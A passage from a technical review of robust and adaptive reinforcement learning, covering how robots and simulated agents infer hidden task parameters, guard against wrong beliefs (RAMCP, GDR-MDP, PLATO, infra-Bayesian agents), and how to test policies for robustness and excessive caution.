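The real robot carried payloads of up to 12 kilograms, which is its own weight, with a high success rate over five trials per setting. With the prediction network switched off and more than 8 kilograms on its back, it rarely fell but did not move forward. On an oily plastic sheet, the full system succeeded in 90 per cent of runs.

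### What the informed teacher cannot show

RMA belongs to a family of methods in which a teacher that knows the task trains a student that does not. Lee points out that the student may be unable to imitate the teacher exactly if the teacher relies on something the student cannot infer from its history. The student then needs either additional sensors or a policy that is robust to the missing fact.

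In the junction example, a teacher that knows the driver's type either goes or waits, so it never demonstrates edging forward. If the student has no early evidence of the driver's type and makes each choice as often as the teacher does, it goes nine times in ten and waits otherwise. It averages 3.7 points, the same as the car that sampled a task, and less than the 4 points it would get by always going.

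*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) uses a theoretical model and simulated walking robots to study when imitation is better than learning without the hidden information. Imitation needs less computation, but it can fail in ways that direct learning does not.

In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use extra sensors during training to help judge how good the robot's actions were. The policy sees only what will be available after training. Training can therefore reinforce looking around before acting. In eight manipulation tasks on three robots, this method produced reliable information-gathering and outperformed earlier methods.

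Another way to gather evidence is to run experiments before training the final policy. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, first make a rough estimate of a robot's parameters $\theta$ from ordinary movements. They then search for a sequence of commands that minimises

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(F(\theta)^{-1}\big),$$

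where $F$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the robot's motion depends on each parameter. Its inverse sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, so a smaller value allows more accurate estimates. The robot performs these movements, the program refines its estimate, and only then does the task policy train in the corrected simulator. Policies trained this way outperformed the alternatives by 42 to 63 per cent in various locomotion tasks. Unlike a Bayes-adaptive agent, the method seeks accurate values for all the chosen parameters, whether or not the later task depends on them.

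### Longer memory

Half a second of history is too short to infer some unknowns. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trains one policy on many different randomly generated robots and gives it a memory of up to about 18 seconds. The memory carries over from one attempt to the next, and training maximizes the total reward over all attempts, so a fall can be worthwhile if the policy learns from it how to walk in later attempts.

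They tested it in simulation on ten robots it had never seen, with 1,000 environments for each. The score is the distance travelled towards a goal, scaled from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON 1, a biped without ankles |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Short memory, told the robot's body plan | 0.78 | 0.07 |
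| Policy trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A long memory helped more here than a short memory combined with a description of the body. Length alone isn't enough, though, since an older type of memory network trained in the same setting averaged only 0.37. The gain from practice also depends on the agent being allowed to fail. The arm with the peg could learn the peg's size if it had a second attempt, but a car that crashes can't apply what it learned at the next junction.

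### Adapting when the task lies outside the training range

Another comparison concerns changes so large that ordinary training does not cover them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, used a TRON 1 that weighs about 19 kilograms. It had to walk either with 15 kilograms on its torso or on a very slippery floor. The narrow training range covered payloads up to 3 kilograms and excluded such low friction, while the wide range covered both conditions. These are the success rates in simulation, averaged over three training runs:

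| Method | Heavy payload | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| RMA with the wide range | 70% | 95% |
| Training for the estimated parameters | 96% | 0% |
| Dai and colleagues | 97% | 99% |

The widely randomized policy stayed stable by crouching and walking on its knees, which Dai and colleagues count as a failure because the robot was supposed to walk upright. RMA, trained on the same range, walked upright, so inference removed much of the excessive caution. RMA's results with the payload varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

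The fourth row shows that a policy trained on a point estimate can fail when the estimate is wrong. The program estimated the payload well enough for a good policy, but on the slippery floor it estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. The resulting policy was trained for a floor with far more grip and failed every time.

Dai and colleagues instead collect about 30 minutes of data under the new condition, use it to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and retrain the policy inside that model. The data come from 20 policies, because a model trained on one policy's movements can make confident errors about all others. In a separate simulated test that held the total amount of data fixed, increasing the number of policies from 1 to 50 raised the retrained policy's normalised return from 0.15 to 0.42, and using 320 raised it to 0.90. More policies helped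 because their varied behaviour can distinguish between explanations that fit one policy's data equally well.

On the real robot, the adapted policies succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on an oily floor, while the original narrow policy failed every trial. The real-world trials did not include RMA, so the evidence that the method outperforms it comes only from simulation. The method also adapts to one condition at a time and needs half an hour of data from that condition, so it cannot help a robot that unexpectedly steps onto oil.

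Even a small change to a robot's body can require this kind of retraining. *SHOES* (2026) found that putting shoes on a four-legged robot made its policy much worse at following commands to walk backwards. To correct this, the paper trains a few small added modules on the real robot and leaves the original policy unchanged.

Before adapting a policy, someone has to notice that the real task lies outside the training range. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) train several critics to agree on familiar simulated tasks and disagree on altered ones. They then apply them to a small set of data from the real task. If the critics disagree too much, the program widens the simulated range and retrains the policy before anyone deploys it. If widening the range never reduces the disagreement,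 the researchers advise stopping to re-examine the randomization and the data.

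## Protecting the agent against wrong beliefs about its task

An agent that acts on a wrong inference can do worse than one that makes no inference. In the unstable system from the previous section, the agent's push acts in one of two opposite directions. If the agent is wrong about the direction, the push meant to remove the deviation quadruples it, whereas doing nothing would only double it.

Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, call this actuator inversion and compare it to a laptop trackpad that scrolls backwards. They warn that an agent inferring its task from a short, noisy stretch of experience can switch to the wrong control rule after a small error, and that an average of two opposite rules may be useless. In their method, the inferred task sets some of the policy network's weights, which makes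 it easier for the agent to reverse its behaviour. The method outperformed domain randomization by 58.1 per cent on average on held-out tasks, but the agent still treats its estimate of the task as certain.

Holding a full belief doesn't solve the problem if the belief is wrong. Suppose one driver in five is aggressive, and the car's model has aggressive drivers slowing down with probability 0.1 at each step and courteous ones with probability 0.7. The car sees the other vehicle slow down three times in a row, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that the driver is aggressive as

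$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1^3}{0.2 \times 0.1^3 + 0.8 \times 0.7^3} \approx 0.0007.$$

However, every driver brakes here because the road bends, so the observations carry no information and the true probability is still 0.2. With the same returns as in the earlier junction example, the car goes at once because it estimates a return of almost 10 points. Going at once actually averages −2 points, while edging forward would have averaged 6.2.

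*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error in an agent's predicted return, with a separate term for task inference. That term is small only if the inferred description predicts next states and rewards nearly as well as the true task label would. The inferred description does not predict them that well at the bend, so the term is not small there.

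### Planning for a wrong prior

*Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) is an early attempt to protect a Bayes-adaptive agent against a wrong prior, the belief it holds before the episode starts. Its method, RAMCP, maximises the tail average over a finite list of tasks. This is equivalent to a game in which an adversary first multiplies the tasks' prior probabilities by up to 1/α, and the agent then acts and learns during the episode as usual.

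RAMCP solves the game by playing it repeatedly. In each round, the agent improves its plan against the average of the priors the adversary has chosen so far. The adversary then solves a linear program to find the worst permitted prior for the agent's average behaviour. Averaging matters because the adversary's latest choice can keep jumping between extremes while the average settles. Sharma and colleagues prove that one version converges to an optimal policy. A faster version has no such proof but gave similar results on a small test problem.

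The larger test was a simplified medical problem. A patient starts at health level 3 on a scale from 0 (death) to 19, and the agent chooses among three treatments without knowing which of 15 response profiles the patient has. The prior gives one profile a probability of 0.25 and each of the others about 0.054. Planning for the average (α = 1) worked best when the prior was right, but its results could deteriorate quickly when the prior was wrong. At α = 0.2, the policy was less sensitive to the prior but had a lower average return when the prior was right. At α = 0.6, the policy had some protection against a wrong prior, and its average return was only slightly lower when the prior was right.

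RAMCP is practical only for short plans, because each simulation tries every possible sequence of actions. With three treatments, there are 81 sequences over four steps and about 3.5 billion over 20. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) adds that the method assumes the uncertainty about transitions has a particular parametric form.

The adversary also changes the belief only once, before the episode, so RAMCP doesn't protect against errors in later updates. At the bend, the adversary could raise the initial probability of an aggressive driver from 0.2 to 0.5 (at α = 0.4), but three misleading observations would still lower it to 0.003, and the car would go. Changing the prior doesn't correct the error, which is in the model of how drivers brake.

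### A worst-case belief at every step

Xu and colleagues, who gave the example of a car that treats every driver as aggressive, proposed a remedy that allows for errors in the agent's belief throughout the episode. Their Group Distributionally Robust MDP (GDR-MDP) sorts tasks into groups. Each episode begins with a random draw of a group $z$, then of a task $m$ from that group with probability $\mu_z(m)$. For example, the groups could be aggressive and courteous drivers, and the tasks within each group could differ in vehicle weight.

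The agent keeps a belief $b(z)$ over groups and updates it as observations come in. An adversary may replace it with any belief in the ambiguity set

$$\mathcal{C}_b = \big\{\hat b : |\hat b(z) - b(z)| \le \xi \text{ for every group } z\big\},$$

where the designer chooses ξ. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\hat b_t \in \mathcal{C}_{b_t}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat b_{0:T}(z)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu_z(m)}\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_m\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

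The agent maximises its average return under the worst sequence of beliefs that stay within ξ of its own. At the bend, with ξ = 0.2, the adversary can raise the probability of an aggressive driver from 0.0007 to about 0.2, and the best policy is then to edge forward.

This problem is intractable if the adversary's choices can depend on each other in arbitrary ways. Xu and colleagues therefore assume b-rectangularity, under which the adversary chooses separately for each belief the agent might hold:

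$$\mathcal{C} = \prod_b \mathcal{C}_b.$$

A choice at one step then places no limit on the next, so the problem has a Bellman equation. Writing $\bar r_m(s,a)$ for the average reward in task $m$,

$$V(b,s) = \max_\pi \min_{\hat b \in \mathcal{C}_b} \sum_z \hat b(z) \sum_m \mu_z(m)\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[\bar r_m(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_m(s' \mid s,a)\, V(b', s')\Big].$$

The adversary's belief $\hat b$ determines the probabilities of the next reward and state, while $b'$ is the agent's belief after its ordinary update. Xu and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation converges to a single solution, and that each repetition multiplies the error by at most γ.

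The assumption brings back some of the caution that comes from letting the task change freely. Suppose the agent is certain its task is harmless, the alternative is a task in which it crashes at the first step, and ξ = 0.2. If the task is fixed and the agent's belief has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of a crash is 20 per cent however long the episode lasts. But the Bellman equation applies the 20 per cent again at every step, so over ten steps the agent plans for a crash probability of $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent.

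A fixed ξ also keeps the agent cautious after the evidence has become strong. With ξ = 0.2, the car never goes straight out, even when it is correctly certain that the driver is courteous, and it loses 2 points each time. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) argues similarly that when an agent learns over a long period in one environment, robustness is valuable while data are scarce, but a constant level of caution later prevents the exploration needed to find the best policy. For a hidden task, ξ could shrink as observations accumulate, but this would be dangerous at the bend, where more observations make the agent more confident in a wrong belief.

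### Whether grouping reduces caution

Xu and colleagues claim that grouping tasks makes the policy less conservative and illustrate this with a single decision. Action A gives a reward of 22 in task 0 and 0 in task 1, while action B always gives 5. Group 0 contains task 0 with weight 0.8 and task 1 with weight 0.2. Group 1 contains only task 1. The agent assigns each group a probability of 0.5, so the probability of task 0 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

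| What the adversary may do | Lowest probability of task 0 | Value of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 8.80 | A |
| Shift the group belief by 0.2 | 0.24 | 5.28 | A |
| Shift the task belief by 0.2 | 0.20 | 4.40 | B |
| Choose any group | 0 | 0 | B |
| Choose any task | 0 | 0 | B |

The second and third rows use the same ξ but let the adversary move different amounts of probability between tasks. Moving 0.2 of the probability from group 0 to group 1 moves only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 from task 0 to task 1. If the adversary over tasks were also limited to 0.16, A's value against it would also be 5.28, and the agent would choose A. The difference in this example therefore comes entirely from protecting against smaller errors.

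Grouping excludes some errors that matter. B is the better action whenever the probability of task 0 is below 5/22, or about 0.23. Suppose the group belief is right but task 0 makes up only 40 per cent of group 0, instead of 80. The probability of task 0 is then 0.2, and A averages 4.4. The agent that guards against errors in its task belief correctly chooses B, while the agent that groups its tasks chooses A. Grouping is useful if the designer knows the make-up of each group well and the agent is likely to confuse one group with another, because it then avoids caution about unlikely errors.

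The general theorem uses the same reasoning as the example. For equal ξ, every policy's worst-case value is at least as high under group beliefs as under task beliefs, because every shift in the group belief corresponds to a permitted shift in the task belief. But a weaker adversary always gives a higher worst-case value, so this result alone doesn't show that the policy will earn more in real tasks. The theorem also compares single shifts of a single belief, not the repeated shifts in the Bellman equation.

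The proof also does not match the definition of the ambiguity set, because it limits the total probability that moves between groups, while the definition limits the change in each group separately. Suppose there are four equally likely groups, the first two containing only task 0 and the others only task 1. With ξ = 0.2, the adversary can raise the first two from 0.25 to 0.45 each, so the probability of task 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An adversary that changed the task probabilities directly could raise it only to 0.7. The theorem holds if ξ limits the total probability moved, or if no two groups share a task.

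### Finding the worst belief with a neural network

In larger problems, a neural network estimates the value $V(p, s')$ of being in state $s'$ with belief $p$. Xu and colleagues search for the worst belief as follows:

1. Start from the agent's current belief and pick one group $i$ at random.
2. Move the probability of every other group $j$ by a small step β in the direction that lowers the value: $p_j \leftarrow p_j - \beta\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\partial V(p,s')/\partial p_j\big)$.
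3. Set $p_i$ so that the probabilities again add up to one.
4. Repeat within the limit ξ, up to a maximum number of steps.

The paper prints a plus sign in the second step, which would raise the value. With two groups and a step size of 0.02, the search takes ten steps to move a belief from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.5). The search relies on the network's gradients, which carry little information early in training, so the agent first trains with exact knowledge of its group.

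Two of the three training algorithms then teach the network to predict the current reward plus the next state's value under the worst belief. The third, used for football, makes actions less likely if a shift in the belief would greatly lower the predicted value.

This only approximates the objective, which concerns an agent that keeps its own belief while the truth is different. The network's input is the belief the agent holds, so changing it estimates what the agent would earn if it held the other belief and acted on it. Suppose a car is certain the driver is courteous, and ξ is 0.2. If the car goes and one driver in five is in fact aggressive, it averages −2. A car that believes one driver in five is aggressive edges forward and averages 6.2, so this estimate greatly understates the harm from being wrong.

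### Experiments with noisy beliefs

Xu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems, with five training runs per method:

- LunarLander: a spacecraft has to land, but its left and right engines may be swapped. This gives two groups, each with two possible engine strengths.
- HalfCheetah: a running robot has one failed joint out of six. Each joint defines a group with three possible body masses, so there are 18 tasks.
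- Google Research Football: three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. The two groups differ in the types of players, which determine whether passing to the wing or running straight at the goal works better. Each group has two levels of player ability.

In all three environments, group training reached a higher average return than flat training, which applies the same kind of adversary to the belief over individual tasks. Flat training was unstable in LunarLander and HalfCheetah, and in football it converged to a lower return. Agents that ignored the belief also did badly, because the current state shows little or nothing about whether the engines are swapped or a joint has failed.

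The researchers then took the best policy from each method and made its beliefs less accurate. In HalfCheetah and football, group training was consistently more robust than the alternatives, including an agent that held the same group belief but trained without an adversary. In LunarLander, results varied much more because crashes carry large penalties. Group training beat an agent trained on the true group only when the beliefs were very noisy, and it beat flat training when the beliefs were fairly accurate.

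In a further test on HalfCheetah, raising ξ to 0.2 improved robustness, but training easily became unstable at 0.25 and above. The main text describes flat training as unstable even at ξ = 0.05, but the appendix reports that it did not collapse at 0.01 or 0.05. At 0.2, flat training collapsed even after 900,000 episodes of training with exact beliefs.

The difference in stability may arise largely because the flat adversary is stronger. If the HalfCheetah agent is certain which joint has failed, each of the three tasks in that group has probability 1/3. At ξ = 0.2, the group adversary can shift a probability of 0.2 away from the correct group. Under the paper's definition, the flat adversary can shift 0.2 away from each of the three tasks, or 0.6 in total. In LunarLander, where ξ was 0.4, the group adversary can shift 0.4 and the flat adversary 0.8. The flat adversary could therefore make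 an agent that was certain of the engine mode consider the wrong mode four times as likely as the right one.

The two methods may fail at about the same point in HalfCheetah when measured by the probability taken from the correct group. Group training became unstable between 0.2 and 0.25. If the appendix is right, flat training was stable at 0.15 (three times 0.05), and the next value tested corresponds to 0.3. Xu and colleagues report that group training stayed more robust than flat training across values of ξ. But they did not run a fair test of grouping, which would match the total probability each adversary can move.

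The beliefs in these experiments were also artificial. At each step, a program that knew the true group sent the agent a signal about it, with a set chance of error, and the agent updated its belief from these signals. The researchers could therefore control the noise precisely. But the experiments don't show how well the policies would work if the errors came from an inference model that learns from the agent's own observations, which might, for example, classify braking at a bend as courtesy.

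### Inferences that fall outside the training range

A belief over known groups of tasks can't represent a task that belongs to none of them. Agents such as VariBAD's instead describe the task with a short list of numbers, called a code, but a new task can produce a code unlike any used to train the policy. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026) address this problem for agents that learn from a fixed dataset in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a more accurate inference network doesn't help by itself, because the policy still hasn't been trained on unfamiliar codes.

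Their method, PLATO, creates such codes by pushing the inferred ones away from the centre $c$ of the current batch:

$$z_i' = z_i + \kappa\,\sigma_d \Big(\frac{d_i}{\bar d}\Big)^2\, \frac{z_i - c}{d_i}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance of code $z_i$ from the centre, $\bar d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances, and κ sets the overall size of the push. A code twice as far out as the average moves four times as far as an average one. Several learned models of the robot's dynamics then simulate a short trajectory for the new code, and the policy trains on this trajectory together with real data. Each simulated step has weight $1/(1+\lambda u)$, where $u$ measures how much the models disagree, so steps with more disagreement count for less.

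PLATO is pessimistic in the sense that it gives less weight to simulated experience that is probably unreliable. Unlike a method with a worst-case objective, it does not search for the task that would hurt the agent most.

PLATO uses the same inference method as CSRO, an earlier algorithm, so comparing the two shows most directly what the extra training adds. These are some of the average returns over five training runs, with standard deviations:

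| Robot and hidden property | CSRO, outside range | PLATO, outside range | CSRO, inside range | PLATO, inside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, friction | 361 ± 80 | 649 ± 27 | 386 ± 111 | 682 ± 18 |
| Humanoid, direction | 624 ± 83 | 806 ± 97 | 632 ± 47 | 858 ± 43 |
| Hopper, mass | 494 ± 59 | 508 ± 26 | 556 ± 31 | 584 ± 12 |
| Hopper, friction | 358 ± 48 | 369 ± 29 | 584 ± 15 | 526 ± 42 |

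PLATO had a higher average outside the training range than five earlier methods in all eight sets of tasks, but some of the margins are too small to be meaningful. With hidden friction, the hopper gained 11 points outside the range (standard error about 25) and lost 58 inside it (standard error about 20). The walker's gain of 288 points is far too large to be chance.

The method assumes that unfamiliar tasks produce codes further from the centre than familiar ones. When Jeong and colleagues replaced the outward push with one in a random direction, results got worse in five of the six tests and better in the sixth, the humanoid. Removing the weights for disagreement made results worse in all six. The tests covered only tasks that extend the training range, such as higher friction, not tasks of a different kind.

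### Infra-Bayesian agents

PLATO and GDR-MDP both start from an inference and allow for errors in it. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI safety research, instead lets an agent leave the probabilities of some possibilities unspecified. It is meant for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. Ordinary Bayesian learning can make such agents confident in wrong beliefs. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working reinforcement learning agent of this kind.

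The agent stores a set $\Psi$ of hypotheses. Each consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset $c$. For a policy with return $f$, the agent calculates

$$\min_{(\lambda\mu,\,c) \in \Psi} \big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + c\big)$$

and chooses the policy for which this is highest. The designer can combine hypotheses in two ways. If there are sensible probabilities, the agent averages over them as a Bayesian would. If there are none, it keeps the hypotheses separate and takes the minimum.

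When the agent updates on an observation, it removes the histories that the observation has ruled out but adds their expected return to the offset. A hypothesis that now looks terrible may have predicted high returns in the cases that didn't occur, and the offset keeps those returns in the calculation. The agent's later choices therefore stay consistent with the plan that was best at the start. The adversary in a b-rectangular problem has no such memory and can start afresh at every step.

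Aryal and colleagues tested the agent only on problems whose state never changes. In the most informative one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is better. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better but not to whether the world is risky. This setup resembles the "choose any group" row in the bandit table, with safe and risky worlds as the groups.

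The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is here the total over all rounds:

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
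| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as one with the right prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about 100 times as high as the Bayesian agent's. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret per round, so a regret of 40 corresponds to choosing it for 100 rounds. The agent always avoids the better arm and never finds out that the world is safe.

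The figures also show how wrong a prior has to be before the infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage. Choosing the risky arm for 100 rounds loses 960 points, which implies a catastrophe about once in 100 pulls, or an expected loss of 10 points per pull. Once an agent knows which arm normally gives the higher reward, avoiding that arm is better on average if the probability of a risky world exceeds 0.4/10, or 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent that put this probability at 5 or 50 per cent would make the same cautious choice as the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent in the experiment puts it at 1 per cent when the true probability is 99 per cent.

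In another test, one arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would do the same. The agents that did worse had priors concentrated on a single extreme case.

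The last test used an environment that responds to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a second box that contains 1 dollar. A predictor puts 10 dollars in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave the second box. Taking only the opaque box is best if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested. But the agent was told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it did not have to infer them.

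These results come from problems much simpler than those facing a robot or car that must infer its task over many steps. The agent handles only a few hypotheses and outcomes, and has no neural network for larger problems. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents but not with RAMCP or other robust methods, which could also have avoided the risky arm. They acknowledge that the agent's regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds, and list decisions over several steps as future work.

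## Testing for robustness and for excessive caution

An agent's average return may be low because its caution provides useful protection, because its caution protects against nothing, or because its training failed. A single score cannot distinguish these causes, so a test needs several measures and several policies for comparison.

### A test procedure

1. Set aside test tasks that play no part in training or in choosing between trained policies. Draw most of them from the distribution the agent is likely to face. Add some from the edges of the training range and beyond, and report those separately.
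2. Train with at least five random seeds, freeze each resulting policy, and run it several times on every test task.
3. For each policy, report the mean over tasks, the tail average at the α chosen before training, and the minimum.
4. Run three other policies on the same tasks: an oracle policy, a policy trained for average return with the same inputs and amount of practice, and a trivially safe policy such as standing still.
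5. Search for tasks worse than any in the test set.
6. Check whether the agent stays cautious after its observations have ruled the danger out.

The performance gap between the agent and the oracle policy roughly measures how much the agent loses by not knowing its task. The gap between the agent and a policy trained for average performance measures the effect of the robust objective. If a policy does no better than standing still in the bad tasks, it has learned nothing useful about them.

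A trained oracle can perform poorly, as it did in some of Xie and colleagues' tests. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) avoids this problem by generating environments whose lowest possible cost is known. It divides a policy's cost by that optimum, so a ratio of 1.2 means the cost is 20 per cent higher than necessary. It compares training methods by the average of this ratio and by how much it varies between environments. This is a good check on a training method, but nobody knows the optimum for a real robot moving across a floor.

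In the third step, the tester should compute the tail average and the minimum for each policy before averaging over seeds, because averaging first can hide a policy's failures. Suppose training with one seed produces a policy that scores 100 with light loads and 0 with heavy ones, and training with another seed produces the reverse. Averaging their scores task by task gives 50 for both loads, and so a minimum of 50. But only one of the policies will control the robot, and each has a minimum of 0.

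The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting uncertainty over several seeds, with tail measures for safety-critical tasks. Its sample code multiplies the standard error by 1.96 to get a 95 per cent interval. With only five seeds the usual multiplier is 2.78, so the interval should be about 40 per cent wider. Running more episodes per policy doesn't remove the need for a wider interval, because extra episodes don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

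### Why the lowest sampled return misleads

If a dangerous group of tasks makes up a share $p$ of all tasks, a random sample of $N$ tasks misses it with probability $(1-p)^N$. With 50 test tasks, this probability is about 8 per cent if the group makes up 5 per cent of tasks, and about 60 per cent if it makes up 1 per cent. The lowest return in the sample also tends to fall as the sample grows, so minimum returns from tests of different sizes are not comparable.

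*Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) gives the sample size that makes a sampled minimum informative. To be confident at level $1-\delta$ that at most a share ε of tasks are worse than the sampled minimum, the tester needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

At 95 per cent confidence, that means 59 tasks for ε = 5 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent, however many parameters are uncertain. But the result limits only the share of tasks that are worse, not how much worse they are. A robot that scores at least 40 in 299 random tasks could still fall down the stairs in one task out of 200.

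A pass mark can be more practical than a minimum. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, derive sample sizes for tests that tolerate $m$ failures:

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(m + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta} + \sqrt{2m\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\Big).$$

With one failure in 129 tasks, for example, a tester can still be 95 per cent confident that the policy fails in at most 5 per cent of tasks. These figures apply to one policy fixed in advance. If the designer picks the best of 20 policies on the same test tasks, a simple correction is to divide δ by 20, and a test with no failures then needs 117 tasks instead of 59.

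Noise has the opposite effect, making the measured minimum too low. Suppose a policy is equally good at 1,000 tasks, and its return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 100. If each task's score is the average of five episodes, the lowest score will be about 145 points below the true value by chance alone (assuming roughly normal returns). The remedy is to rerun the lowest-scoring tasks with fresh episodes and report only the new results.

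### Grids and trained adversaries

A grid covers the range evenly, so it can find a dangerous corner that random draws would rarely reach. *RRLS*, a benchmark by Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), tests policies on a grid. But with ten values per parameter, a grid has 100 tasks for two parameters and ten billion for ten. A grid can also miss a narrow band of bad tasks between its points.

The average over a grid can also misrepresent ordinary performance. In *RRLS*, the mass of the Ant's torso ranges from 0.1 to 3.0, but the standard value is 0.33, so most robots in the grid are far heavier than the standard one. The average is a fair measure of ordinary performance only if such heavy robots are common in use.

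*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) compares two ways to find the worst tasks for a training method that adds those tasks one at a time. One is a grid, and the other is an evolutionary search, which keeps adjusting the parameters towards lower returns. On the scale where M2TD3 scores 1, the worst-case score was 2.04 with the grid and 1.88 with the evolutionary search. The evolutionary search therefore scored only slightly lower, and it should work better than a grid when there are many parameters. In one humanoid problem, the worst task found had masses of 7.21 and 14.41. Based on the values listed in the paper, the grid seems to stop one step short of the upper limits, which are 8 and 16 in *RRLS*. When the worst task found is on the edge of a grid, there may be a worse one outside it.

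For rare failures, random testing can cost more than training did. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand for 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000. They trained a network to predict failures from the starting conditions, using the many falls from earlier in training. The tester then draws a large number of starting conditions and runs only the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the agent fails. These are the median numbers of episodes needed to find one failure:

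| Problem | Random testing | Guided by predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The same predictions can speed up estimates of how often the agent fails. The tester samples each starting condition $x$ in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is its normal probability and $f(x)$ is its predicted risk. The tester then multiplies each observed failure by the ratio of the condition's normal probability to its sampling probability. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average as long as the predicted risk is above zero for every condition that can cause failure.

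The search depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. A habit that the agent develops late in training, such as freezing whenever a sensor reading looks unusual, might not appear in the earlier data.

Another test is to freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it from scratch. *UACER* (2025) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* both do this, in addition to testing over a range of physical parameters. The adversary left over from training is a weaker test, because the agent has already practised against it. If a search finds a task that the agent handles badly, that is a real weakness, provided the task could occur in use. A search that finds no such task is only weak evidence that the agent is robust, because the search itself may have failed.

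### Telling caution from failed training

Suppose a walking robot carries a load of unknown weight, and its return is the distance it covers plus 10 points for staying upright. These invented results show the three outcomes next to the comparison policies:

| Policy | Mean | Worst tenth of tasks | Minimum | Spread of mean between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 95 | 80 | 70 | 2 |
| Average-trained | 85 | 20 | 5 | 3 |
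| Standing still | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Justified caution | 78 | 60 | 45 | 3 |
| Excessive caution | 50 | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Failed training | 30 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

With justified caution, the robot scores about 12 points lower in nine tasks out of ten and 40 points higher in the tenth. The excessively cautious robot scores 35 points lower on average and is no safer in the worst tenth of tasks. After failed training, the robot does worse in the worst tasks than if it had stood still, and rerunning the training with another seed might give a very different mean score.

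Real results can be harder to classify. *RRLS* includes NR-MDP, a method whose adversary interferes with the agent's actions. On robots with altered masses and friction, NR-MDP scored −0.58 both on average and in the worst case, on a scale where ordinary training scores 0. A likelier explanation than failed training is that the agents learned to withstand disturbed actions, which the test did not include. Their average scores on Hopper and Walker hardly varied between seeds, and the HalfCheetah agent earned about 11,000 points against NR-MDP's own adversary.

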